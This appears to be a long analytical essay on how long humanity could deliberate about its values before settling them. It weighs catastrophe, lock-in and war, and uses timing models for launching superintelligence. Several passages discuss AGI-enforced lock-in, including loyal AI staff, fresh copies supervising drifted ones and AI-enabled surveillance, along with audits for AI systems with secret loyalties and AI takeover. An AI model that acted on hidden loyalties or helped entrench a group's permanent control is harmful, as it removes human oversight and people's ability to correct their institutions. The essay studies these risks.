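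The two arguments determine how much of the many-actor risk counts as excess hazard. Suppose ten states each have a 0.01% yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, and each of the 45 pairs of states has a yearly risk of catastrophic war of 0.001% if values are settled and 0.003% if they are not. The total risk is 0.145% a year with settled values and 0.235% without, so the excess hazard is 0.09% a year. If doubt about values instead made the states more willing to compromise and lowered each pair's risk below 0.001%, settling values would increase the total risk.

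### One dominant power or several

A single dominant power would remove most of these problems, since it would have no equal to race or fight. But nobody else could correct its mistakes. Bostrom warns that such a world order has a "single point of failure", because a government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Whether many powerful actors are more dangerous than one depends on whether a disaster requires one of them to fail or all of them. If any of ten actors can cause extinction, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so over some period, the total risk is 65%. If a moral error becomes permanent only when all ten adopt it, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the risk is one in ten billion. With a single actor, the risk is 10% in both cases. Societies that trade and talk with one another don't make independent errors,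 so the protection is weaker than this calculation suggests, but even three partly independent societies are much less likely to all make the same mistake than one society is to make it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers how a dominant power might arise without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI it can control decides whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then quickly designs much more capable successors, the project could automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building superintelligence, which would make it a world government in practice. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is least likely to get that far, because its own government could take control first.

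MacAskill and Hadshar want such a project to belong to several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They think most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people, and that extending representation to all eight billion would add much less. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They want the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the satellite organisation Intelsat had. They hold these views weakly, and recommend them only to the extent that one takes the possibility of a world government seriously.

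A coalition of this kind could combine a single decision on dangerous technology with several independent judgements about whether to use it. But it would face Fearon's problem both among its members and with other countries. Members who had gained control of the world might refuse to renegotiate. Countries outside the project would have reason to steal its AI models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack before it succeeded. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend sharing the benefits with these countries and giving them credible assurances of sovereignty. They would find such assurances hard to believe, though, because the project would soon be strong enough to ignore them.

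The alternative is a stable balance between a few powers. Each could shelter people and ideas that another suppressed, and none could make its own values permanent for everyone. *How to make the future better* identifies preventing the emergence or dominance of autocracy as a key way to keep options open, and a balance would at least prevent dominance. MacAskill and Hadshar describe how other countries might preserve a balance by threatening war, or by withholding parts essential for making computer chips, until the leading country shared its AI. Withholding parts is much safer, because a balance that depends on threats of war adds to the yearly risk.

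At the invented rates from the ten-state example, three powers with unsettled values would face a risk from accidents and war of about 0.039% a year, compared with 0.235% for ten powers and 0.01% for one. A single power would be safer than three only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below about 3% per century. That comparison assumes that the three remain evenly matched. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) suggests that who controls the development of AGI might matter less than how people handle the fight for control. During a reflection, the most dangerous years may be those in which one of several powers is about to pull ahead. Any guarantees would have to be in place before then, while the others still have something to bargain with.

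## What is lost if values are fixed too early

A power that became stronger than its rivals could end the period of reflection without killing anyone, by making its present values permanent. People could also agree to end it, if they grew tired of waiting or felt sure they already knew which values were right. The loss would depend on how long the chosen values lasted and on how much better people might have chosen with more thought.

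### How an institution could keep its goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The outcome must also have been notably uncertain beforehand. Extinction is one example. Another would be several groups setting off into space in different directions, so that nobody could ever coordinate them again. In *global value lock-in*, all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

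By this definition, an outcome can be locked in even if someone has the power to reverse it. A dictator who could step down tomorrow but never will has still locked in his rule. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the considered view of a society that has thought for centuries and is still willing to change its mind. The only objection to settling values early is therefore that people would know less when they chose.

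Their main argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Founders of institutions today can leave little more than written rules, and later generations have to guess how the founders would have applied them to new problems. With AGI, founders could store a mind that understood their goals and could judge cases they never foresaw.

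Digital storage would protect that mind from physical decay. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance of error falls to 0.03%. With nine copies, it falls to about one in 80 million.

The institution would also need loyal staff. Many regimes have fallen because their own soldiers or officials turned against them, but AI systems could replace these people. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to make its own reliable. Its systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could use a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, and have fresh copies supervise those that had run longer.

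The institution would then have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. With loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, it could watch everybody if necessary. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely people are to attempt it.

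### Mechanisms that could make early choices last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that events in the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. Some of the mechanisms he describes would give people more control over what comes after them. A dominant power could build an AGI to enforce a constitution, and periodically reload the original AGI to check that its successors still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty.

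Immortality would let rulers keep power instead of passing it to successors. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who chose to die could still design the people and AI systems that came after them. If a dictator's subjects were all designed to sincerely approve of him, he would not need secret police.

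A free society could also entrench its moral views by designing its successors. Moral progress may depend on new generations who are free to disagree with their parents, so it could stop if parents chose their children's values. People might even fix their own values. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure could push others to make similar changes.

Other mechanisms would remove the shocks that brought down past regimes. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no outside competitors. If a dictator ruled it, he would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill thinks anyone who won such a position would be more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

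If several powers survived, a lasting advantage for defenders could preserve whatever division of territory existed then. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, allowing the first groups to claim them to keep them indefinitely. Settlement might begin soon after AI speeds up research. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

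A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. A world government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This process works only if each stage is safer than the one before. If every stage carried a 10% chance of losing power, the government would have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. If the chance began at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have an 81% chance of ruling indefinitely.

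MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, weighted by their probability. In a simple case, the long-run future is equally likely to be excellent or worthless. The expected variance would then fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events before 2100 would settle which one happens. It would fall by the same amount if those events were certain to make one of the two outcomes about 79% likely. MacAskill's figure is therefore consistent with either a few decisive events or many partial ones. It is a personal judgement, not a calculation from data.

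### Whether fixed values would last

History gives reason to doubt that a regime could be permanent. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out future permanence, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot. He adds that technology may remove the main causes of past change, such as death and new inventions.

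Removing one cause at a time may achieve little, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. If that is right, immortality would matter mainly when combined with something else, such as an army of loyal AI systems.

Copying also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the copies share. If a new argument led one copy of an AI judge to reinterpret its constitution, the same argument would probably persuade an identical copy. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They think a determined institution could avoid the problem by banning troublesome ideas and, if necessary, halting philosophy and technology. That might keep its values stable for millions of years, but an institution that halted technology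 too soon might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

The survival formula applies to tyrannies as well as to periods of reflection. To be likely to last a million years, a regime would need a yearly chance of collapse as tiny as the yearly chance of catastrophe must be for a reflection of the same length.

However, the collapse of a rigid regime would not necessarily make the future open again, because an equally rigid one might replace it. A regime could also do permanent damage in a few centuries if it gave away ownership of other star systems in that time. Even if most attempts at lock-in failed, one success could be enough, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will eventually enter one.

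### How much a poor choice would cost

Early lock-in costs little if the values people fix are nearly as good as the ones they would have reached later. MacAskill and Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), provide a simple model for comparing this loss with the loss from catastrophe. The expected value of the long-run future is approximately

*S* × *F*,

where *S*, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. They measure *F* as a fraction of the best feasible future, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They count an event as a catastrophe if it practically guarantees a future worth within 0.1 percentage points of nothing.

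MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates the model with numbers close to his own views. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one in expectation. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do exactly as much good, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1. Raising *F* to 100% would add 72 percentage points, which is 36 times the gain from removing all the risk. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

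*S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)].

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value given survival (*F*) | Gain from perfecting the future ÷ gain from removing all risk |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think the true ratio is probably on the order of 100.

The risk that a period of reflection can justify depends on the proportional improvement it brings. In the same example, if settling now would be completely safe and secure 10% of the best feasible value, then a reflection with a 20% risk of catastrophe breaks even when it raises that value to 12.5%.

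Anyone who uses the model this way has to adjust it. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can change the chance of surviving later centuries, so this chance drops out of their comparisons. A reflection that lasts for centuries changes that chance, so *S* has to cover the whole period.

They also argue that preventing catastrophe may be worth less than it first appears, because the worlds most at risk tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. On average, *F* is 10%. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run, and the expected value of *F* falls to 1.9%. Similarly, a reflecting society that kept narrowly avoiding catastrophe would have reason to doubt that its deliberation was going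 well.

Extinction might not leave the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if humans did not. If such civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than people usually suppose. But lock-in by a powerful human or AI civilisation could prevent anyone else from using the same resources.

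A low *F* means there is a lot to gain, but more thought might not bring those gains. MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because progress is too difficult. The same doubt applies to a long reflection.

### Whether surviving futures differ much

Bostrom has suggested that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this kind of view Dichotomy and argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). If Bostrom is right, preventing catastrophe is nearly all that matters, and little is lost by fixing values early as long as they are good enough for people to keep improving on them.

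MacAskill and Assadi doubt that civilisations would improve so reliably. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so that his preferences wouldn't change. Even if he eventually had more wealth than he could enjoy, he might spend the rest on endless temples to his favourite god rather than on doing good.

Another argument for Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. A peaceful and happy society of 100 billion people might already be close to that limit, and then most surviving futures would be about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi answer that suffering has no such limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Surviving futures could therefore differ enormously in how bad they are.

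Dichotomy would also follow if the best uses of resources were thousands of times better than ordinary ones, because any future that missed them would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether they are, but think Dichotomy would not follow even then, because different groups will probably control different resources. If the groups that use resources best hold a tenth of them, the future has roughly a tenth of its possible value. Increasing their share before lock-in would make the future better without preventing any catastrophe.

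MacAskill and Assadi also give a case in which reducing extinction risk does harm. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make every later period 5% less valuable. The government would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of its full value, but someone who cared only about existential risk would still choose it.

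A different objection is that reflection would not lead people to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that most people would converge on an accurate view of what is good. People with different ethical views agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate values more exactly, a life designed for the greatest pleasure and a life designed to satisfy the most preferences may have little in common. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to people walking from the same point in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people with different starting values might still reach different conclusions.

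This objection lowers the expected benefit of waiting, and their estimate of *F* allows for it. MacAskill once put the value of a surviving future below 1% of what it might be, then revised that to nearly 10%, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. Early lock-in could still be harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly great future is that some people find the right view and trade with everyone else, but global value lock-in might leave those people with nothing to trade.

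### Lock-in as a second hazard

Unwanted lock-in, like catastrophe, can end a period of reflection at any time. Here "lock-in" means only the less drastic cases, in which civilisation survives with mediocre or needlessly narrow aims, because an inescapable dystopia already counts as an existential catastrophe.

Write *h* for the yearly rate of catastrophe and *k* for the yearly rate of unwanted lock-in. The chance that a reflection lasts *T* years is

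exp[−(*h* + *k*)*T*].

If both rates are constant, catastrophe accounts for a fraction *h*/(*h* + *k*) of the failures and lock-in for the rest.

The table shows the results of a 200-year reflection in which *h* is 0.1% and *k* is 0.3%, and how they change if either rate falls. All the rates are invented.

| Yearly rates | Reflection finishes | Catastrophe first | Lock-in first |
|---|---|---|---|
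| Catastrophe 0.1%, lock-in 0.3% | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| No catastrophe, lock-in 0.3% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Catastrophe 0.1%, lock-in 0.03% | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Catastrophe 0.1%, no lock-in | 82% | 18% | 0% |

If catastrophe were the only risk, the reflection would have an 82% chance of finishing. The risk of lock-in lowers that to 45%. Removing catastrophe entirely would raise the chance only to 55%, because lock-in would end many of the reflections that catastrophe would otherwise have ended.

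Lock-in is three times as likely as catastrophe at these rates, but it may do less damage. Lock-in still causes the larger expected loss if the locked-in future is worth less than two-thirds of what a completed reflection would have achieved. Many locked-in futures could easily be that poor under MacAskill's estimate that surviving futures average 5% to 10% of the best feasible value, but few would be under Bostrom's view.

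Nobody has measured the rate of lock-in. If MacAskill's one-third meant a one-in-three chance that everything would be decided by 2100, the total rate would be about 0.5% a year, and more than half of it would come from causes other than extinction and AI takeover. That part would be close to the invented 0.3%, but his estimate also covers good outcomes and partial changes. The rate would probably change over time, rising as AI made it easier to hold power permanently and falling if people found reliable ways to prevent that.

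Lock-in can also be harder to notice than catastrophe. A group whose control of the army's AI systems made it too powerful to remove might let public debate continue for centuries. People would believe they were still reflecting on their values when the group had already decided the outcome.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that if lock-in has to happen, it should favour open-minded and exploratory values. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he adds that eliminating the risk of lock-in would be even better. But people may be unable to eliminate it without making something permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could change only in a few approved ways, such as through democratic voting or moral reflection, but an institution that powerful carries the same danger of permanent rule as a worldwide enforcer.

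Less sweeping protections could help too. *Here Are The Pathways* describes audits to find AI systems with secret loyalties, because such systems could help a small group stage a coup. If such protections cut the lock-in rate to a tenth, as in the third row of the table, the reflection would have a 77% chance of finishing. Waiting preserves humanity's options only while people protect them. Without protection, at the rates in the first row, people who tried to wait 200 years before choosing their values would probably never get to choose.

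## How long to deliberate when waiting is dangerous

Another year of deliberation is worthwhile only if the improvement in the final choice outweighs that year's existential risk. People deciding when to launch superintelligence face the same trade-off. Most of the mathematics comes from work on that decision and applies to settling values with few changes.

### A rule for when to act

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimalist model that Binder published in 2021. In the model, humanity faces a yearly extinction risk *h* until somebody launches a superintelligence. Humanity then achieves its full potential if the launch succeeds and goes extinct if it fails. The only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

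Let *S(t)* be the chance of surviving until time *t*, and *P(t)* the chance that a launch at that time would succeed. The overall chance of success is *S(t)* × *P(t)*, and it changes at the rate

*S(t)* × [*P′(t)* − *hP(t)*].

Waiting is worthwhile as long as *P′*/*P*, the proportional yearly growth in the chance of a successful launch, is greater than *h*, the yearly extinction risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 52%, the proportional gain is 4%, so waiting is worthwhile if that year's extinction risk is below about 4%.

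If safety research lowers the chance of a failed launch, *q*, at a constant rate *k*, then *P* is 1 − *q* and *P′* is *kq*. Setting *kq* equal to *h*(1 − *q*) gives the risk at which to launch:

*q* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

If waiting carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, that takes 39 years and gives an overall chance of success of 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

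If the yearly risk never falls below some minimum, waiting forever guarantees extinction, so even a very dangerous launch is eventually better than none. Even research that made a launch perfectly safe could justify only a limited wait. If a launch today had a 50% chance of success and the yearly risk were 0.1%, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving 693 years, so waiting that long for a perfectly safe launch would be no better than launching now.

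Actors who face a greater danger will accept a greater launch risk. A war could destroy a government, its people and its ideals without ending humanity. If the government puts the yearly threat to itself at 1%, the launch risk it accepts rises from 1% to 9%, and in the example it launches after 17 years instead of 39. Launching then is rational by the government's own standards, but it exposes everyone else to about nine times the risk that would be best for humanity.

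Binder infers that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase existential risk. A technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% would bring it below this government's limit, and the government would launch immediately. Within the model, though, it would have launched about three years later without the technique, at a risk of 9%. Publishing the technique therefore does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have prevented the launch in the meantime.

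### Applying the rule to moral deliberation

For moral deliberation, replace the chance of a successful launch with *v(t)*, the value of the choice people would make if they settled their values at time *t*. As an illustration, let

*v(t)* = 1 − 0.7e^(−0.01*t*),

where 1 is the value of the best possible choice. Settling today would secure 30% of that value, and each year of deliberation closes about 1% of the remaining gap. Setting *v′*/*v* equal to *h* gives a best stopping time of 100 × ln[0.7(0.01 + *h*)/*h*] years. The last row of the table assumes that AI makes deliberation ten times as fast. All the inputs are invented.

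| Yearly risk | Gap closed each year | Best time to stop | Chance of surviving until then | Value of the choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 426 years | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 204 years | 82% | 91% | 74% |
| 1% | 1% | 34 years | 71% | 50% | 36% |
| Above 2.3% | 1% | At once | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 43 years | 96% | 99% | 95% |

The expected value depends only on the ratio of the speed of deliberation to the yearly risk, so deliberating ten times as fast raises it as much as cutting the risk tenfold. If AI made deliberation ten times as fast but also raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1%, the best stopping time would fall to about 20 years, but the expected value would be 74%, the same as without the AI.

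At a yearly risk of 0.1%, stopping a century too early lowers the expected value from 74% to 68%, and stopping a century too late lowers it to 71%. A thousand-year reflection would be worth 37%, not much better than settling today. After 10,000 years, almost none of the expected value would remain.

Ten thousand years would be the best length only if deliberation were very slow and the world very safe. If deliberation closed only 0.01% of the gap each year, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.0035%, and the expected value would still be only 52%. Anyone who proposes such a long reflection therefore needs a reason to think people would still be learning important things after thousands of years.

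The value that an immediate choice would secure also affects the best stopping time, but much more at some levels than at others. If settling today would secure only 10% of the best value, the upper end of MacAskill's estimate for surviving futures, the best stopping time at a risk of 0.1% a year would be 229 years instead of 204. If it would secure 90%, as someone who expects most surviving civilisations to do well might think, the best time would be about ten years. People who agree on the risk and on the speed of moral progress can therefore still disagree about whether to have a long reflection.

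The rule also assumes steady progress. Suppose deliberation achieves nothing for a century and then a breakthrough raises the value of the choice from 30% to 90%. Each year before the breakthrough adds risk but no gain, so people following the rule would stop immediately and get 30%. But waiting the full century at a risk of 0.1% a year has an expected value of 81%. When progress is uneven, people have to compare whole plans instead of weighing only the next year.

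### Which risks count

Binder's model assumes that success ends all danger. Settling values would not do that, since asteroids and most weapons would remain. Let *g* be the yearly risk that remains after values are settled, and suppose that most of the value lies at some fixed later date *D*, perhaps millions of years away. If people settle at time *t*, the chance that civilisation reaches that date is

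exp[−*ht* − *g*(*D* − *t*)] = exp(−*gD*) × exp[−(*h* − *g*)*t*].

Only the second factor on the right depends on when people settle, so the rule should use the excess hazard, *h* − *g*, in place of *h*. If the risk is 0.1% a year during the reflection and would be 0.08% a year afterwards, the excess hazard is 0.02% a year and the best stopping time rises from 204 to 358 years. Humanity has only a 70% chance of surviving that long, but it would face most of that risk even if it stopped reflecting sooner.

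This correction depends on when the value arrives. Suppose the benefits begin only when people settle, and civilisation faces a constant risk afterwards. The good period then has the same expected length whenever it begins, so the whole risk of not surviving until it begins counts against waiting, including the part that would have continued after people settled.

If settling values would not lower the yearly risk at all, the excess hazard is zero, and danger is no reason to stop deliberating, but the slow loss of reachable galaxies still is. With Ord's figure for that loss, one part in five billion a year, the best stopping time in the illustration is about 1,700 years. By then, deliberation has closed nearly all of the gap, and another year of it would gain less than would be lost to the expansion of the universe.

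### Lock-in and wrong turns

The rule can also allow for unwanted lock-in. Write *x* for the excess hazard, *ℓ* for the yearly rate of unwanted lock-in and *u* for the value of the locked-in future. If progress is steady, another year of deliberation is worthwhile as long as

*v′* > *xv* + *ℓ*(*v* − *u*).

A catastrophe destroys the whole value of the choice, while lock-in destroys only the difference between that value and *u*, the value of a locked-in future. With an excess hazard of 0.1% a year and no lock-in, the best stopping time is 204 years. Adding a lock-in rate of 0.3% a year, with a locked-in future worth 10%, reduces it to 97 years and gives an expected value of 52%. If protections cut the lock-in rate to a tenth of that, the best stopping time rises to 183 years and the expected value to 70%. A society that is bad at preventing lock-in should therefore plan a much shorter reflection,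 or work on preventing lock-in first.

Deliberation can also go wrong without anyone seizing power. A debate might take a permanent wrong turn that nobody notices, for example because a persuasive but mistaken theory becomes part of every child's education. If the chance of this is 0.1% each year, and the values people finally choose are then worth 10% as much, the best stopping time at an excess hazard of 0.1% falls from 204 years to 148.

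Even in a perfectly safe world, the same chance of a wrong turn would make it best to stop after about 215 years. To justify an unlimited reflection, people would need both full existential security and ways to notice and reverse moral mistakes, so that a wrong turn was rarely permanent.

### Stopping in response to evidence

People do not have to choose the stopping date in advance. Bostrom compares fixed launch dates with a policy that depends on safety tests. In his model, the initial launch risk is unknown, with seven equally likely values ranging from 1% to 99%. Developers run another test each time research has removed a further fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk.

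In one scenario, developers without tests do best to wait 3.9 years, and launch with an average risk of 22.9%. With tests, they wait 5.05 years on average and the average risk falls to 20.6%. That delay averages 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. In another scenario, with faster research, tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the average risk rises slightly. Tests help in both cases because developers can adjust the delay to how safe a system looks.

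A reflecting society could do something similar. Suppose moral deliberation is equally likely to work as in the illustration or to achieve nothing. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the best fixed stopping date is about 178 years away and has an expected value of 49%. If people could tell after 50 years whether they were making progress, and stopped if they were not, the expected value would be 51%. If they could tell after ten years, it would be 52%.

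Testing moral progress is much harder than testing a machine. Growing agreement might mean people are finding better answers, or that dissenters have stopped speaking up. A society could look for more specific signs, such as whether groups that start from different assumptions and work separately reach the same conclusions.

The danger can change too. Suppose people have deliberated for a century at an excess hazard of 0.1% a year when a crisis raises it to 2%, and settling values would end that risk. Their choice is now worth 74%, and another year would improve it by only about a third of a per cent. They do best to settle immediately if they expect the crisis to last more than about five years, and otherwise to keep deliberating through it. Any rule of this kind gives people who already want to settle a reason to exaggerate the danger.

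People may also keep putting off the end of the reflection. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. When the planned date comes, they decide to wait a little longer, and they reason the same way at the next one. This can happen even if no individual is inconsistent, because each generation of decision-makers may have its own good reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay of superintelligence, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

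### What delay costs future people

How much delay matters in itself depends on whose interests count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted the interests of everyone who might ever live. He calculated that if humanity could settle the local supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each of its roughly ten trillion stars, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

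Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for someone who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of what they could support. If the resources would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of them. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves as much in expectation, so Bostrom judged it worth a delay of over ten million years.

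That comparison leaves out the danger of the wait, so it doesn't show that people can safely wait ten million years. If a delay removes one percentage point of risk but adds an excess hazard of 0.1% a year, the benefit is gone after about ten years. For the delay to break even over ten million years, the excess hazard would have to be about one in a billion a year.

### What delay costs people alive today

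Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has more reason to hurry, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. In a 2026 paper, he works out that case, setting aside possible future generations and analyzing when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%.

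When people can wait for safer systems, the best risk at which to launch is

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (2.5%), *m*₁ the chance afterwards (0.07%), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. This closely resembles Binder's rule, but ordinary death takes the place of extinction. The numerator is an excess hazard, because people would still face some risk of dying after a successful launch. If research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, the acceptable risk is about 19%. It was about 1% when the only danger in waiting was a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Most of the difference comes from counting deaths from disease and old age, which do not threaten humanity's survival.

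The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best delay before launch:

| Launch risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

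An early launch is best when research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while slow research lowers it too little to justify the years people lose by waiting. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and research is fairly slow.

Other assumptions can greatly change an individual result. With an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of it a year, it is best in the basic model to launch at once. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once again. If people are also averse to risking the years they already have, the best delay is about four years.

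Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. His slogan for pausing at that stage is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI is possible, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, then slows down. The best pause at that point is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 5.7 years if it is 99%.

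The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 10% of it a year, then by the same formula someone with ten years left should want a launch within about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

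These results concern the launch of superintelligence, which could happen without settling anyone's values. If AI could cure diseases while people continued to debate what is good, existing people would have no medical reason to end the debate. But if such cures became available only once values were settled, the excess hazard for existing people would be about 2.4% a year. In the illustration of moral deliberation, they would do best to settle their values almost immediately.

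### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being, not their preferences. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to launch anyway on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. He would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

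Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic: advancing a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when criticized. If readers attack the case for haste, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wouldn't argue that the view is correct, and doesn't hold it all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also thinks it helps to study one part at a time when ethics is complicated. On consent, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it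 doesn't answer Häggström's question about who should decide.

One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in risking human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments still behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But the model gives future people no weight at all, which is very different from giving them less weight.

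The basic model's short delays depend on caring almost exclusively about people alive today. One commenter reworked the model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of it a year, the delay before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this lowers the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tested.

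The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. A commenter worried that the owners of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, in which case a longer life would be no benefit. Another problem is that, under a footnote in the paper, the launch risk can be read as the share of people killed. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the simple test. Few people would accept such a launch, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide when a decision could kill most of the people it is meant to benefit.

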